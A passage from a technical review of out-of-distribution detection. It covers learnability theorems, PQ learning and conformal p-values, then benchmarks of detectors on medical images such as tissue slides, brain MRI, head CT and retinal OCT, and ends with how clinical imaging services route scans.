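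The two groups of results also cover different detectors. Fang and colleagues assume training on ID data alone, so their theorems do not apply directly to outlier exposure or to methods that adapt to unlabelled test images. Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to any fixed score for single inputs, however the developer obtained it, so even a score learned with example outliers does no better than chance on some shifts.

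## Conditions under which detection can be learned

The impossibility theorems apply when the ID and OOD data can follow almost any pair of distributions. Detection becomes learnable if the developer can rule out enough of these pairs. Most of the assumptions that do this concern the OOD data, so ID data alone cannot confirm them.

### Finite input spaces

Fang and colleagues prove positive results for problems with finitely many possible inputs. Their Theorem 8 covers the case of one known class and all pairs of distributions with disjoint supports. It assumes that the hypothesis space contains the rule that accepts every input and, for each input, at least one rule that flags it. Detection is then learnable under risk if and only if that space contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that flags every input.

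Such a rich hypothesis space is sufficient because the algorithm can memorise its training data and reject everything else. It then misses no OOD inputs, and its only false alarms are ID inputs that were not in the training data. With $m$ possible inputs and $n$ training examples, the expected share of ID inputs it wrongly rejects is at most about $0.37\,m/n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

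The rich space is also necessary. Suppose the ID data are spread evenly over any group of inputs, and the OOD source could be any single input outside the group. The training data look the same whichever input that is, so a successful algorithm must eventually accept the whole group and flag everything else. The hypothesis space must therefore contain the rule that does this.

Digital images meet the finiteness condition, but Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a no-free-lunch theorem that shows why this doesn't help. Suppose there are $3N$ possible inputs, with the ID data spread evenly over $2N$ of them and the OOD data over the other $N$. After $N$ training examples, at least half of the ID inputs are still unseen, and nothing distinguishes them from the OOD inputs. If a share $\alpha$ of later inputs is OOD,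 flagging all the unseen inputs has a risk of at least $(1-\alpha)/2$, and accepting them all has a risk of $\alpha$. For any algorithm, some division of the inputs gives an expected risk of at least

$$
\min\left\{\alpha,\ \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\right\}
$$

When ID and OOD inputs are equally common, the bound is 0.25. To avoid it, an algorithm for 32 by 32 pixel colour images would need more than $10^{7397}$ training examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The algorithm would also need a network that could accept or flag almost any combination of all the possible images of that size, and nobody could build one.

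Fang and colleagues extend the finite case to fully connected networks. They show that some network size makes detection learnable for all disjoint pairs of ID and OOD distributions if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They assume that the loss for confusing two known classes is no greater than the loss for flagging an ID input as OOD.

Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer*, claim the same for transformers under the same assumption. They say two sizes are sufficient. One is a narrow network whose number of layers grows exponentially with the input size. The other is a two-layer network whose width depends on the input size and the number of classes. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Theorem 8, because a network of fixed size cannot produce almost every pattern on an arbitrarily large set of inputs.

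Zhou and colleagues also give a lower bound on what they call the probability of learnability, roughly the share of the data distribution on which a transformer of limited size can learn detection. With $K$ known classes and $n$ possible inputs, it has the form

$$
(1-e)^{(K+1)^{n+1}}
$$

where $e$ is an approximation error that shrinks as the network gets wider. For two classes and an error of one in a million, the bound is 0.84 with ten possible inputs but practically zero with twenty. They use the theory to motivate a training method, GROD, that generates synthetic outliers and penalises the network for misclassifying them. They report state-of-the-art results on images and text, but acknowledge that experiments can hardly validate the theorems, partly because training tends to stop at local optima.

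### Finitely many ID distributions

Fang and colleagues also consider infinitely many inputs but only finitely many ID distributions, each of which may occur with any number of OOD distributions. They prove in Theorem 11 that, if the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable under risk if and only if a condition called compatibility holds. Compatibility means that for every ID distribution and every $\epsilon > 0$, a single rule comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest ID risk and, for each OOD distribution that may accompany that ID distribution, within $\epsilon$ of the lowest OOD risk. When the condition holds, the excess risk can shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

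Compatibility is stricter than the linear condition, which considers one OOD distribution at a time. In the earlier case, all ID inputs are at 2 and the OOD inputs are either all at 1 or all at 3. If each rule accepts everything on one side of a cut-off, no single cut-off works for both OOD distributions, so compatibility fails. If the hypothesis space also contains intervals, compatibility holds because the interval from 1.5 to 2.5 accepts the ID inputs and rejects the OOD inputs from both distributions.

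With finitely many ID distributions, the algorithm only has to identify which one produced its training data and apply the rule prepared for that distribution. Fang and colleagues argue that this fits practice, because researchers design detectors with a few datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But under the theorem, the algorithm can depend on the exact distributions, which researchers cannot determine from a collection of images.

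They also prove learnability when the OOD data are spread out. Their Theorem 12 assumes that an equal mixture of ID and OOD data has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere in a space of finite volume. It also assumes that some available rule has zero risk and that the hypothesis space has limited flexibility. For one known class, a short argument shows why this works:

1. Among the rules that accept all the training data, choose the one that accepts the smallest volume. With enough data, its ID risk is low.
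2. This rule accepts no more volume than the perfect rule. The OOD volume it wrongly accepts is therefore no larger than the ID volume it wrongly flags.
3. The ID density is at least $2/b$ where there are ID data, and the OOD density is at most $2b$. The OOD risk is therefore at most $b^2$ times the ID risk.

With $b = 10$, an ID risk of 0.05% guarantees an OOD risk of at most 5%. The assumption is unrealistic for raw pixels, because ID and OOD photographs together occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The rest is almost empty, so $b$ would have to be enormous.

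### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

Fang and colleagues' definition requires one sample size that works for every pair in the domain space. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability and add a weaker, non-uniform version, in which the algorithm determines when to stop drawing ID examples and the number it draws may depend on the pair. For any chosen $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, it must eventually stop and return a rule whose risk is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

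Suppose the ID data form an unknown number of equally common clusters, each far from the others. No fixed sample size is enough for every number of clusters, but for any particular number, an algorithm that keeps drawing ID examples will eventually find nearly all the clusters. It can determine when to stop by measuring how often new examples fall outside the clusters it has already found.

Garov and Chaudhuri propose a cautious general algorithm called the maximal zero OOD risk procedure. It considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the training data, and accepts an input only if none of the OOD distributions in those pairs could produce it. If the assumptions about the domain space are correct, this rule has no misses, but its false alarms may not disappear as the training data grow.

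The table summarises their results, where a distribution's support is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

| Assumptions | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | no | no |
| Supports more than a known distance apart | yes | if the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, smooth ID or OOD density | yes | if the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
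| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, continuous ID distribution | yes | not in two or more dimensions |

Here "no" means that detection is not learnable over the whole domain space that the assumptions allow, though it may still be learnable over a smaller part. The definitions also allow the algorithm to use the share of OOD inputs, $\alpha$, but this makes no difference when a perfect rule exists. If the mixed risk is below $\epsilon$ times the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, then the ID risk and the OOD risk are both below $\epsilon$.

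### An interval on the number line

Detection is uniformly learnable in one dimension when the ID support is convex, which means it is an interval. Suppose ID inputs follow a continuous distribution that fills an interval, and all OOD inputs lie outside it. An algorithm can accept everything between the smallest and largest of its $n$ training examples. This range lies inside the ID interval, so the algorithm misses no OOD inputs.

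The false alarm rate follows from the order of the values. A new ID input and the $n$ training examples are $n+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank. The detector flags it only if it is the smallest or the largest, so the expected share of false alarms is

$$
\frac{2}{n+1}
$$

Averaged over possible training sets, the false alarm rate is 5% for $n = 39$ training examples and 1% for $n = 199$, whatever the shape of the distribution. With 199 examples, there is still about a 9% chance that the rate exceeds 2%.

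In more dimensions, the convex hull takes the place of the range. It is the smallest convex region that contains all the training examples. A detector that accepts only inputs inside the hull still has no misses, but it can raise many more false alarms. If nearly all ID inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon inside the disc, and almost every new point on the edge falls outside it.

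If the ID distribution is continuous and has a convex support, it has no probability on the edge of that support, so the convex hull of the training data eventually contains nearly all of the ID probability, but this can take a lot of data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and with 512 features, the hull of each class's images has no volume. If each class had a continuous distribution with a convex support, a detector that flags anything outside these hulls would flag every new image.

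### Gaps too small to see

Fang and colleagues' Theorem 5 on disjoint supports relied on a limited hypothesis space. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that even an algorithm with every possible rule available, and as many examples as it wants, has an expected risk of at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on some pair. The proof compares two situations:

- The ID data are uniform between 0 and 1, and the OOD data are elsewhere.
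- The ID data are the same except for a tiny gap in the interval, whose probability moves to a distant point. All OOD inputs are at one point inside the gap.

If the gap is small enough, a training sample will almost certainly be the same in both situations. Suppose the algorithm accepts, on average, a share $p$ of the interval. In the first situation, its risk is at least $(1-\alpha)(1-p)$. In the second, if the gap is at a point that the algorithm accepts with probability at least $p$, its risk is at least about $\alpha p$. These bounds are equal at $p = 1-\alpha$, where both are $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and any other $p$ makes one of them larger.

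The example also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable if the hypothesis space is learnable in ordinary supervised learning and, for each pair, contains a rule whose ID and OOD risks are both close to their lowest values. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample needs only the class of rules that each flag one point of an interval, which has a VC dimension of 1.

### A fixed distance between ID and OOD

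The proof fails if every OOD input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from all ID inputs, because the gap around an OOD input can no longer shrink. A learner can then accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example without any misses. Its false alarms disappear as the examples cover more of the ID data.

If the ID support also has a diameter of at most $R$, one sample size is enough for all pairs. In $d$ dimensions, the proof divides the space around the data into $M$ small cubes, with

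$$
M < \left(\frac{2\sqrt{d}\,R}{\tau}\right)^d
$$

Any two points in the same cube are at most $\tau$ apart, so a single training example is enough for the learner to accept the whole cube. Cubes that each contain less than $\epsilon/M$ of the ID probability add up to less than $\epsilon$, so the learner can afford to miss them. It will find all the others with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of examples is at least

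$$
\frac{M}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}
$$

With $R = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 2,400 examples in one dimension, 155,000 in two and $10^{21}$ in ten. The bound is loose, but exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. With these values of $R$ and $\tau$, the space can hold about $5^d$ points more than $\tau$ apart, and each of them could be ID or OOD. By the no-free-lunch argument, an algorithm needs more than a third as many examples as there are points, which is over 30 trillion in 20 dimensions.

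Detection on real data may require far fewer examples, because only the cubes that contain ID data matter. If the features of ID images lie close to a low-dimensional surface, most of the cubes are empty. This may explain why distance-based detectors often work on far-OOD images. Fang and colleagues state that the nearest-neighbour detector learns far-OOD detection if the input space is bounded and closed and the known classes are learnable.

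But the gap between ID and OOD inputs must exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Feature collapse can remove it, and then the theorem does not apply. Developers also rarely know $\tau$, so they set the distance threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs. If that threshold is larger than the true gap, the detector is no longer guaranteed to catch every OOD input.

Smoothness can replace a fixed distance. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which limits how quickly a density $f$ can change:

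$$
|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\,\lVert x-y\rVert^{\gamma}
$$

for known constants $C$ and $\gamma$. If the OOD density is smooth and the supports are disjoint, it must be zero at every ID input and low nearby. For example, in one dimension with $C = \gamma = 1$, at most 1% of OOD inputs can lie within 0.1 of a given ID input. Accepting small regions around the training examples therefore adds few misses. If instead the ID density is smooth, it must be low near every OOD input, so the learner can estimate the ID density and accept only regions where it is high enough. These are among the few positive results for near-OOD data, but for photographs nobody knows the constants.

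### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A detector can also learn about OOD inputs from the data it receives in use, even if nobody labels them. Franc, Paplham and Prusa, in *SCOD*, study systems that should reject both OOD inputs and ID inputs that the classifier would mislabel. The system must accept at least a share $t$ of ID inputs. Subject to that, it minimises $1-c$ times the error rate among accepted ID inputs plus $c$ times the share of OOD inputs it accepts, where $c$ is a weight that the user chooses. The optimal system rejects the inputs with the highest values of

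$$
r(x) + \frac{c\,t}{1-c}\,g(x), \qquad g(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}
$$

where $r(x)$ is the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong if $x$ is ID. With $c = 0.5$ and $t = 0.95$, a blurred cat with $r = 0.3$ and $g = 0.01$ gets about 0.31. A fox that the network confidently labels "dog", with $r = 0.05$ and $g = 4$, gets 3.85, so the system rejects the fox first.

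Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn this rule for all distributions from ID data alone. Their method, POSCOD, also uses an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs, which a developer could record in service. If a share $\pi$ of the mixture is OOD, its density relative to the ID density is

$$
\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} = 1-\pi+\pi\,g(x)
$$

POSCOD trains a classifier to tell the mixture from the ID sample, uses the classifier's output to estimate how many times as likely an image is in the mixture as in the ID data, and solves for $g$. If $\pi = 0.1$ and an image is five times as likely in the mixture, $g$ is 41. POSCOD also estimates $\pi$, which is possible only if the OOD distribution is not itself partly made up of ID data. The formula for the classifier's output is exact if the ID and OOD features are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix.

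The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Each figure is the quantity the system minimises, averaged over all values of $t$ with $c = 0.5$, so lower is better. The middle column gives the best figure among the listed methods that did not use the mixture.

| OOD images | Softmax baseline | Best without the mixture | POSCOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.5% | 17.0% | 6.4% |
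| NINCO | 13.6% | 13.0% | 7.4% |
| iNaturalist | 9.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| Textures | 12.2% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 11.1% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

POSCOD gains most on SSB-hard, the most difficult near-OOD set. But half of the images in its training mixture were OOD, and those OOD images came from the same dataset as the test images. Franc and colleagues report that the results hold for a wide range of other OOD proportions. The proportion may also change after training, but the type of OOD input must stay the same, so the result does not show how the detector would handle a new type.

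In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) compute how each unlabelled input in the mixture would change the classifier's weights in training. They select as likely outliers the inputs whose effect differs most from that of the ID data, then train a second classifier to distinguish these from the ID data. They prove bounds on the errors of both steps, provided that ID and OOD data affect the weights differently enough.

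### Guarantees about answers instead of origins

Other guarantees concern how often a model is wrong on the inputs it accepts. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) introduced PQ learning in *Beyond Perturbations*. The algorithm receives labelled examples from a training distribution $P$ and unlabelled inputs from an arbitrary test distribution $Q$. It must rarely reject inputs from $P$ and rarely give wrong answers on the inputs from $Q$ that it accepts.

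A classifier can learn which test inputs to reject if the correct labels under both the training and test distributions follow one rule from a known set with a finite VC dimension. The algorithm looks for rules that fit the training data but disagree about many test inputs, and rejects the inputs on which they disagree. For example, suppose the correct rule labels every animal above some unknown weight "dog" and every lighter one "cat", and the training data contain cats up to 4 kg and dogs from 6 kg. The algorithm may reject a 5 kg animal because rules that fit the data can disagree about its label. It can accept an 80 kg animal, though it is heavier than any in training, because every rule that fits the data labels it "dog".

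A PQ learner can accept OOD inputs, as long as it labels them correctly. The guarantee does not cover inputs that have no correct label, such as a horse shown to a cat-and-dog classifier.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced testable learning with distribution shift in 2023. In this framework, an algorithm examines a set of new data and either rejects the whole set or returns a classifier with a guarantee of low error on it. If the distribution of inputs has not changed, the algorithm must, with high probability, return a classifier. This suits a developer who wants to check a new source of data before using it, but it does not identify individual OOD inputs.

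### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods guarantee a limit on false alarms and make no assumption about OOD data. The developer takes any score and computes it for $n$ ID inputs not used in training, called the calibration set. The p-value of a new input $x$ depends on how many calibration inputs score no higher than $x$:

$$
p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}
$$

The detector flags $x$ if its p-value is at most a chosen level $a$. If $x$ comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, the chance of a false alarm is at most $a$. As with the interval, this is because the new input is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, and ties can only raise its p-value. With 199 calibration inputs and $a = 0.05$, the detector flags an input if at most nine of them score no higher than it does. For an ID input, the chance of this is at most 10/200.

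The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 199 inputs and no ties, the false alarm rate varies between sets with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false alarm limit of 1% requires at least 99 calibration inputs.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms in a batch of inputs below a chosen limit.

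Conformal p-values limit false alarms but not misses. If the score were a random number, the p-values would still keep false alarms to 5%, but about 95% of OOD inputs would go undetected. With ASH on the Swin-B network, the share of undetected inputs would be even higher.

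## Tests of detectors on medical images

Developers of medical software cannot foresee every OOD input, but they can list the main kinds. A scan may show the wrong organ or come from the wrong modality (the type of imaging, such as CT or MRI). It may come from an unfamiliar scanner or patient group, contain an artefact, or show a disease that was absent from training. These shifts call for different responses:

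| Shift | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong organ or modality | a liver scan sent to a model for head scans | stop |
| Artefact or processing error | missing slices, blur from movement | stop if it could change the answer |
| New scanner or protocol | a different X-ray exposure | continue if the model is still accurate |
| New patient group | healthy people, when all training patients had tumours | continue if the model is still accurate |
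| New disease | a stroke shown to a model for Alzheimer's disease | stop and refer to a doctor |

The tags that describe the content of medical image files can mislead in large clinical datasets, according to Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023) in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*. Images of the wrong organ or modality may therefore be harder to catch than they ought to be.

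Researchers disagree more about whether detectors should flag scans from new scanners or protocols. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for survival prediction, separates ID from OOD scans by settings such as exposure time and X-ray tube current. This is a covariate shift, which many detectors are designed to ignore. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that detecting such shifts can matter more in medicine than training models to cope with them, because training data are often scarce or private. A model trained on X-rays may cope with a low-contrast X-ray but will probably fail on a CT scan, even though the correct diagnosis is the same. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore count a covariate shift as near-OOD if it is large enough to make the model's answers unreliable.

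### OpenMIBOOD and later results

OpenMIBOOD compares 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 datasets, using three classifiers. One sorts small crops from tissue slides into dividing cells, lookalikes and other tissue. Another recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and a third distinguishes MRI brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people. The near-OOD data include slides of other cancers, operations with other instruments, and brain scans with strokes or tumours. The table gives the near-OOD AUROC for each classifier and the average FPR95.

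| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgery | Brain MRI | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 12.0% |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 48.8% |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 51.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 62.6% |
| Softmax baseline | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 92.3% |

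The softmax baseline and the energy score perform close to chance or below it. In the surgery test, the classifier labelled many robotic instruments from operations on pigs as "grasper". Its average confidence in that label was 94% for the robotic instruments and 79% for in-distribution images.

The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector performs far better than the others, but it was tuned on OOD examples from the same datasets as the test images. It also relies heavily on differences between scanners. It almost perfectly separated ID slides from slides of a different cancer in another species, which came from a different scanner and institution. It did much worse on slides of another cancer in the same species that came from the same scanner and institution as the ID slides.

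This sensitivity can cause needless rejections. On slides that differed from the ID data mainly in the scanner used, the detector's AUROC was 0.992, so it would flag nearly all of them at the usual threshold. If the classifier still labels these slides correctly, a hospital that buys a new scanner would lose the use of a classifier that still works.

Later detectors have come close to this result without OOD examples. Krumpl and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.949 for PRISM on OpenMIBOOD, compared with 0.841 for Mahalanobis++ and the 0.984 mentioned earlier for the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector. These averages include far-OOD data, so they are not comparable with the table. The part of PRISM's score that measures features outside the main subspace reached 0.957 alone, but did much worse than the full score on photographs.

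Medical versions of CLIP have also improved results on the tissue slides. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.974 on far-OOD slides with UniMedCLIP, but only 0.546 on near-OOD ones. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) raised the near-OOD figure to 0.875 with the same model. Its detector combines an image's similarity to every text description at several layers with visual features, then computes a Mahalanobis distance from unlabelled ID images. With BioMedCLIP, another medical model, a Mahalanobis distance on the visual features alone did better, so the text does not always help.

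### Does a flag predict a poor segmentation?

Many medical models segment scans rather than classify them, which means they mark every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) that belongs to a tumour or other target. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) trained one model to mark lung nodules on chest CT and another to mark vestibular schwannomas, which are tumours of the balance nerve, on brain MRI. They tested six existing detectors on 13 distribution shifts.

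They also built a deliberately simple baseline that uses no neural network:

1. Resample every scan to the same voxel size and scale its brightness values to between 0 and 1.
2. Count the share of voxels in each brightness range, which gives a histogram.
3. Compress the histograms with principal component analysis.
4. Score a new scan by its distance from the nearest training histogram.

The histogram does not record where the voxels are, so shuffling them would destroy the anatomy without changing the score. Even so, this baseline had the lowest average FPR95, at 25%. The best existing detector, which compresses network features by singular value decomposition (SVD), had 31%, and a winning method from a medical anomaly-detection challenge had 38%. The other four detectors were not designed for segmentation, and the best of them, Generalized ODIN, had 59%.

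The study also measured segmentation quality with the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the model's marking and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no overlap. On ID scans, it averaged 0.50 for lung nodules and 0.92 for schwannomas. The table compares the Dice scores on some of the shifts with the share of OOD scans that each detector missed.

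| OOD scans | Dice score | Missed by histogram baseline | Missed by SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, new scanners | 0.18 | 88% | 89% |
| Chest CT, COVID-19 patients | 0.00 | 54% | 75% |
| Abdominal CT | 0.03 | 51% | 13% |
| Head CT | 0.21 | 0% | 0% |
| Brain MRI, new scanners | 0.89 | 0% | 0% |
| Brain MRI, another tumour | 0.86 | 0% | 0% |
| Brain MRI, simulated movement | 0.91 | 0% | 58% |
| Brain MRI, simulated local damage | 0.57 | 47% | 33% |

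The two detectors often flagged the wrong scans. Both flagged every MRI scan from new scanners, although the segmentations were nearly as good as on in-distribution scans. On chest CT from new scanners, the Dice score fell from 0.50 to 0.18, but both detectors missed almost nine in ten scans. This is probably because MRI brightness varies between scanners, which makes scans from a new scanner easy to distinguish, while CT brightness follows a calibrated physical scale.

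The averages and spread of the Dice scores suggest that a scan with no target scored 1 if the model marked nothing and 0 otherwise. So the model probably marked nothing, correctly, on about 86% of the scans with another tumour, and flagging those scans would withhold a correct result. Vasiliuk and colleagues make the same point about scans of healthy people. They also accept that their datasets may differ in more ways than the one they name.

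Graham and colleagues tested more directly whether a detector can filter out scans that a segmentation model would get wrong. Their models mark bleeding on head CT scans. The near-OOD data were damaged scans, not scans showing a new disease, and were made by applying 15 artificial faults to each of 47 head scans. The far-OOD data were ten sets of scans that showed other organs or came from MRI.

The segmentation models' confidence did not reliably reveal false detections. On far-OOD scans, the models often marked nonexistent bleeds with as much confidence as real ones. On head scans with reduced brightness, false bleeds tended to get higher confidence than real ones, with an AUROC of at most 0.36 for telling real from false.

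The researchers instead use a generative model in two parts. A network compresses a scan of about 6.4 million voxels into a grid of 1,573 codes, each chosen from a list of 256. A transformer then predicts each code from the earlier ones, and the scan's score is the sum of the log-probabilities. The compression helps because it discards fine texture. When trained on images of clothes and tested on handwritten digits, a transformer that used raw pixels showed the usual reversal, scoring the digits higher than the clothes, but one that used compressed codes did not.

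The detector separated all ten far-OOD sets perfectly from ordinary head scans. It also had an AUROC of 1.00 for scans with the skull removed, an altered background or reduced brightness. It performed at chance on scans with weak noise (0.49) and close to chance on scans mirrored left to right (0.55).

The score also predicted segmentation errors. Ordinary head scans had an average log-likelihood of −5,803, and rejecting scans below −7,000 would have removed most of those on which the segmentation model marked many false bleeds. Graham and colleagues argue that missing the mirrored and slightly noisy scans need not matter, because the segmentation model marked few false bleeds on them.

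That argument leaves out harms that a count of false bleeds does not measure. On a mirrored scan, a correctly marked bleed appears on the wrong side of the head. On a scan with the top slices missing, the model could not mark a bleed in the missing part. These scans had an average log-likelihood of −6,382, so most would pass the −7,000 threshold.

This model dates from 2023, and some later detectors for medical scans use diffusion models instead, including the diffusion-trajectory methods described earlier.

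### Unseen diseases of the retina

A new disease is a harder test because the rest of the scan can be ordinary. Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, studied optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image cross-sections of the retina. They trained a classifier on 2,343 scans to recognise a normal retina and three forms of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It told these classes apart well, with an average AUROC of 0.981.

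The near-OOD data were OCT scans of three other diseases: diabetic macular oedema, retinal vein occlusion and Stargardt disease. The far-OOD data were ordinary photographs of the back of the eye. The last two rows of the table are for a network with an extra "reject" class, trained on four scans of each of the three diseases.

| Network and score | New diseases | Eye photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, largest softmax probability | 0.691 | 0.613 |
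| Ordinary, Mahalanobis distance | 0.656 | 0.894 |
| Ordinary, cosine distance between features | 0.851 | 0.994 |
| With reject class, probability of that class | 0.935 | 0.671 |
| With reject class, cosine distance between features | 0.911 | 0.992 |

The cosine distance measures the angle between a scan's features and the nearest class average, so it ignores the length of the feature vector. It far outperformed the Mahalanobis distance. Araújo and colleagues attribute this difference to features that do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Differences in vector length may also have contributed, as they did for the ImageNet classifiers in the Mahalanobis++ experiments.

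With a dozen examples, the reject class detected the new diseases well, and with eight scans per disease its AUROC reached 0.964. But it often failed to detect eye photographs, which look nothing like its examples. Applying the cosine distance to the same network gave nearly the same result on the diseases and still detected the photographs easily.

The benefit depended on which diseases the examples showed. Both diabetic macular oedema and vein occlusion cause fluid to collect in the retina. In the training data, only "wet" macular degeneration did so, and the network had probably learned to treat any fluid as a sign of it. Examples of either fluid-related disease helped correct this. Examples of Stargardt disease, which does not cause fluid, hardly improved detection of the other two.

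Results on skin photographs are more encouraging. Araújo and colleagues cite *Does your dermatology classifier know what it doesn't know?* (Roy and colleagues, 2022), in which training with examples of many rare conditions improved detection even of conditions not among the examples. The wide range of conditions may explain the difference, but dermatologists can collect photographs far more cheaply than eye clinics can collect and label OCT scans.

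### Why results on photographs transfer badly

Gutbrod and colleagues ran the same 24 detectors on ImageNet-1K and got different rankings. Feature-based detectors tended to do better on medical images, while those based on probabilities or logits tended to do better on photographs. ViM came closest to working on both, with average AUROCs of 0.807 on the medical tests and 0.721 on ImageNet-1K.

Feature-based detectors are still not a safe choice in medicine. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the softmax baseline on the new retinal diseases. Araújo and colleagues also describe a 2021 chest X-ray study by Berger and colleagues, in which the Mahalanobis detector was the best on photographs but did worse than the baseline in one of the medical tests. ODIN was the best there, although it is among the weaker detectors on OpenMIBOOD.

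Several properties of medical images probably contribute. Gutbrod and colleagues point to their low variation. The standard deviation of pixel brightness averaged about 0.15 for the tissue slides and surgical images, compared with 0.23 for ImageNet-1K. Medical classifiers also have few classes, so ID features may form compact groups that suit distance scores. The researchers present this as a hypothesis to test.

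The anatomy is much the same in every scan, and a disease may change only a tiny part of it. At the resolution Graham and colleagues used, a round lesion one centimetre across fills about 520 of 6.4 million voxels, or 0.008% of the scan. Averaging features or uncertainty over the whole volume can hide such a small change. Averaging only over the region that the model marks avoids this problem but gives no score when the model marks nothing. Vasiliuk and colleagues had to give such scans an arbitrary score of zero in one of their detectors.

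Small datasets also make it harder to estimate the covariance matrix for a Mahalanobis distance. The schwannoma model had only about 160 training scans in total, while CIFAR-100 has 500 images for each class.

### Rare diseases and other gaps

Many published tests are much easier than clinical use. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a detector on 50 brain MRI images and 50 OOD images, which were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. The test lacked harder cases, such as brain CT and MRI slices with artefacts, a limitation noted in the paper. Tests with artificial faults can also favour particular detectors. In Vasiliuk and colleagues' study, the challenge winner detected simulated local damage best, a task for which its training had prepared it well, but it missed 73% of scans with simulated movement.

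Rare diseases are the most serious gap because researchers can test only diseases for which they have scans. The retinal study had just 19 test scans of Stargardt disease. Even if a detector caught all 19, its true miss rate could still be as high as 15%, at the 95% confidence level. For a disease with three scans, the same calculation gives 63%. Pooling rare diseases into one OOD set gives a more stable average, but it can hide a disease that the detector always misses.

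A rare disease can also be a problem when the training data includes it. Muchuchuti and Viriri (2026), in *Adaptive Gating and Focal Debiasing for robust few-shot retinal disease classification*, note that classifiers trained on unbalanced data favour the common classes. A detector may also favour them, since a few unusual scans have little influence on what it learns as normal. If a known disease makes up 1% of ID scans, a detector could flag every case of it as OOD and still accept 95% of ID scans overall. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 would reveal this unless researchers reported false alarms separately for each disease.

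## Detectors in clinical imaging services

A hospital that runs AI models on its scans has to decide which scans each model receives and what happens to the results. An OOD detector is only one of the checks involved, and it usually runs after simpler ones.

### One scan's route

In a service with an OOD detector, a scan would go through four stages:

1. Software reads the file's metadata, such as the body part, the type of imaging and the scanner settings, and selects the models meant for that kind of scan.
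2. A quality check looks for faults such as missing slices, and the OOD detector gives the image a score.
3. If the scan passes, the diagnostic model processes it.
4. The result goes to a radiologist. If the scan fails a check, the service can withhold the result, attach a warning to it, or refer the scan to a radiologist without running the model.

The first stage catches many wrong inputs without machine learning. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs models on scans from a hospital's image archive. At the Montreal Heart Institute, the software created 607 jobs for three models between 6 June and 22 July 2026. The models analyse coronary angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. The software rejected 92 of the jobs before running a model because the imaging study contained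 no suitable angiogram. Clinicians see a reason for each missing result, so they can tell a skipped scan from a normal one.

Metadata rules can also stop a model from receiving suitable scans. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report on 17 models in use at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. One MRI model's weekly number of runs fell to zero after the text describing the scans changed. An OOD detector would not have detected the problem, because no scans reached it.

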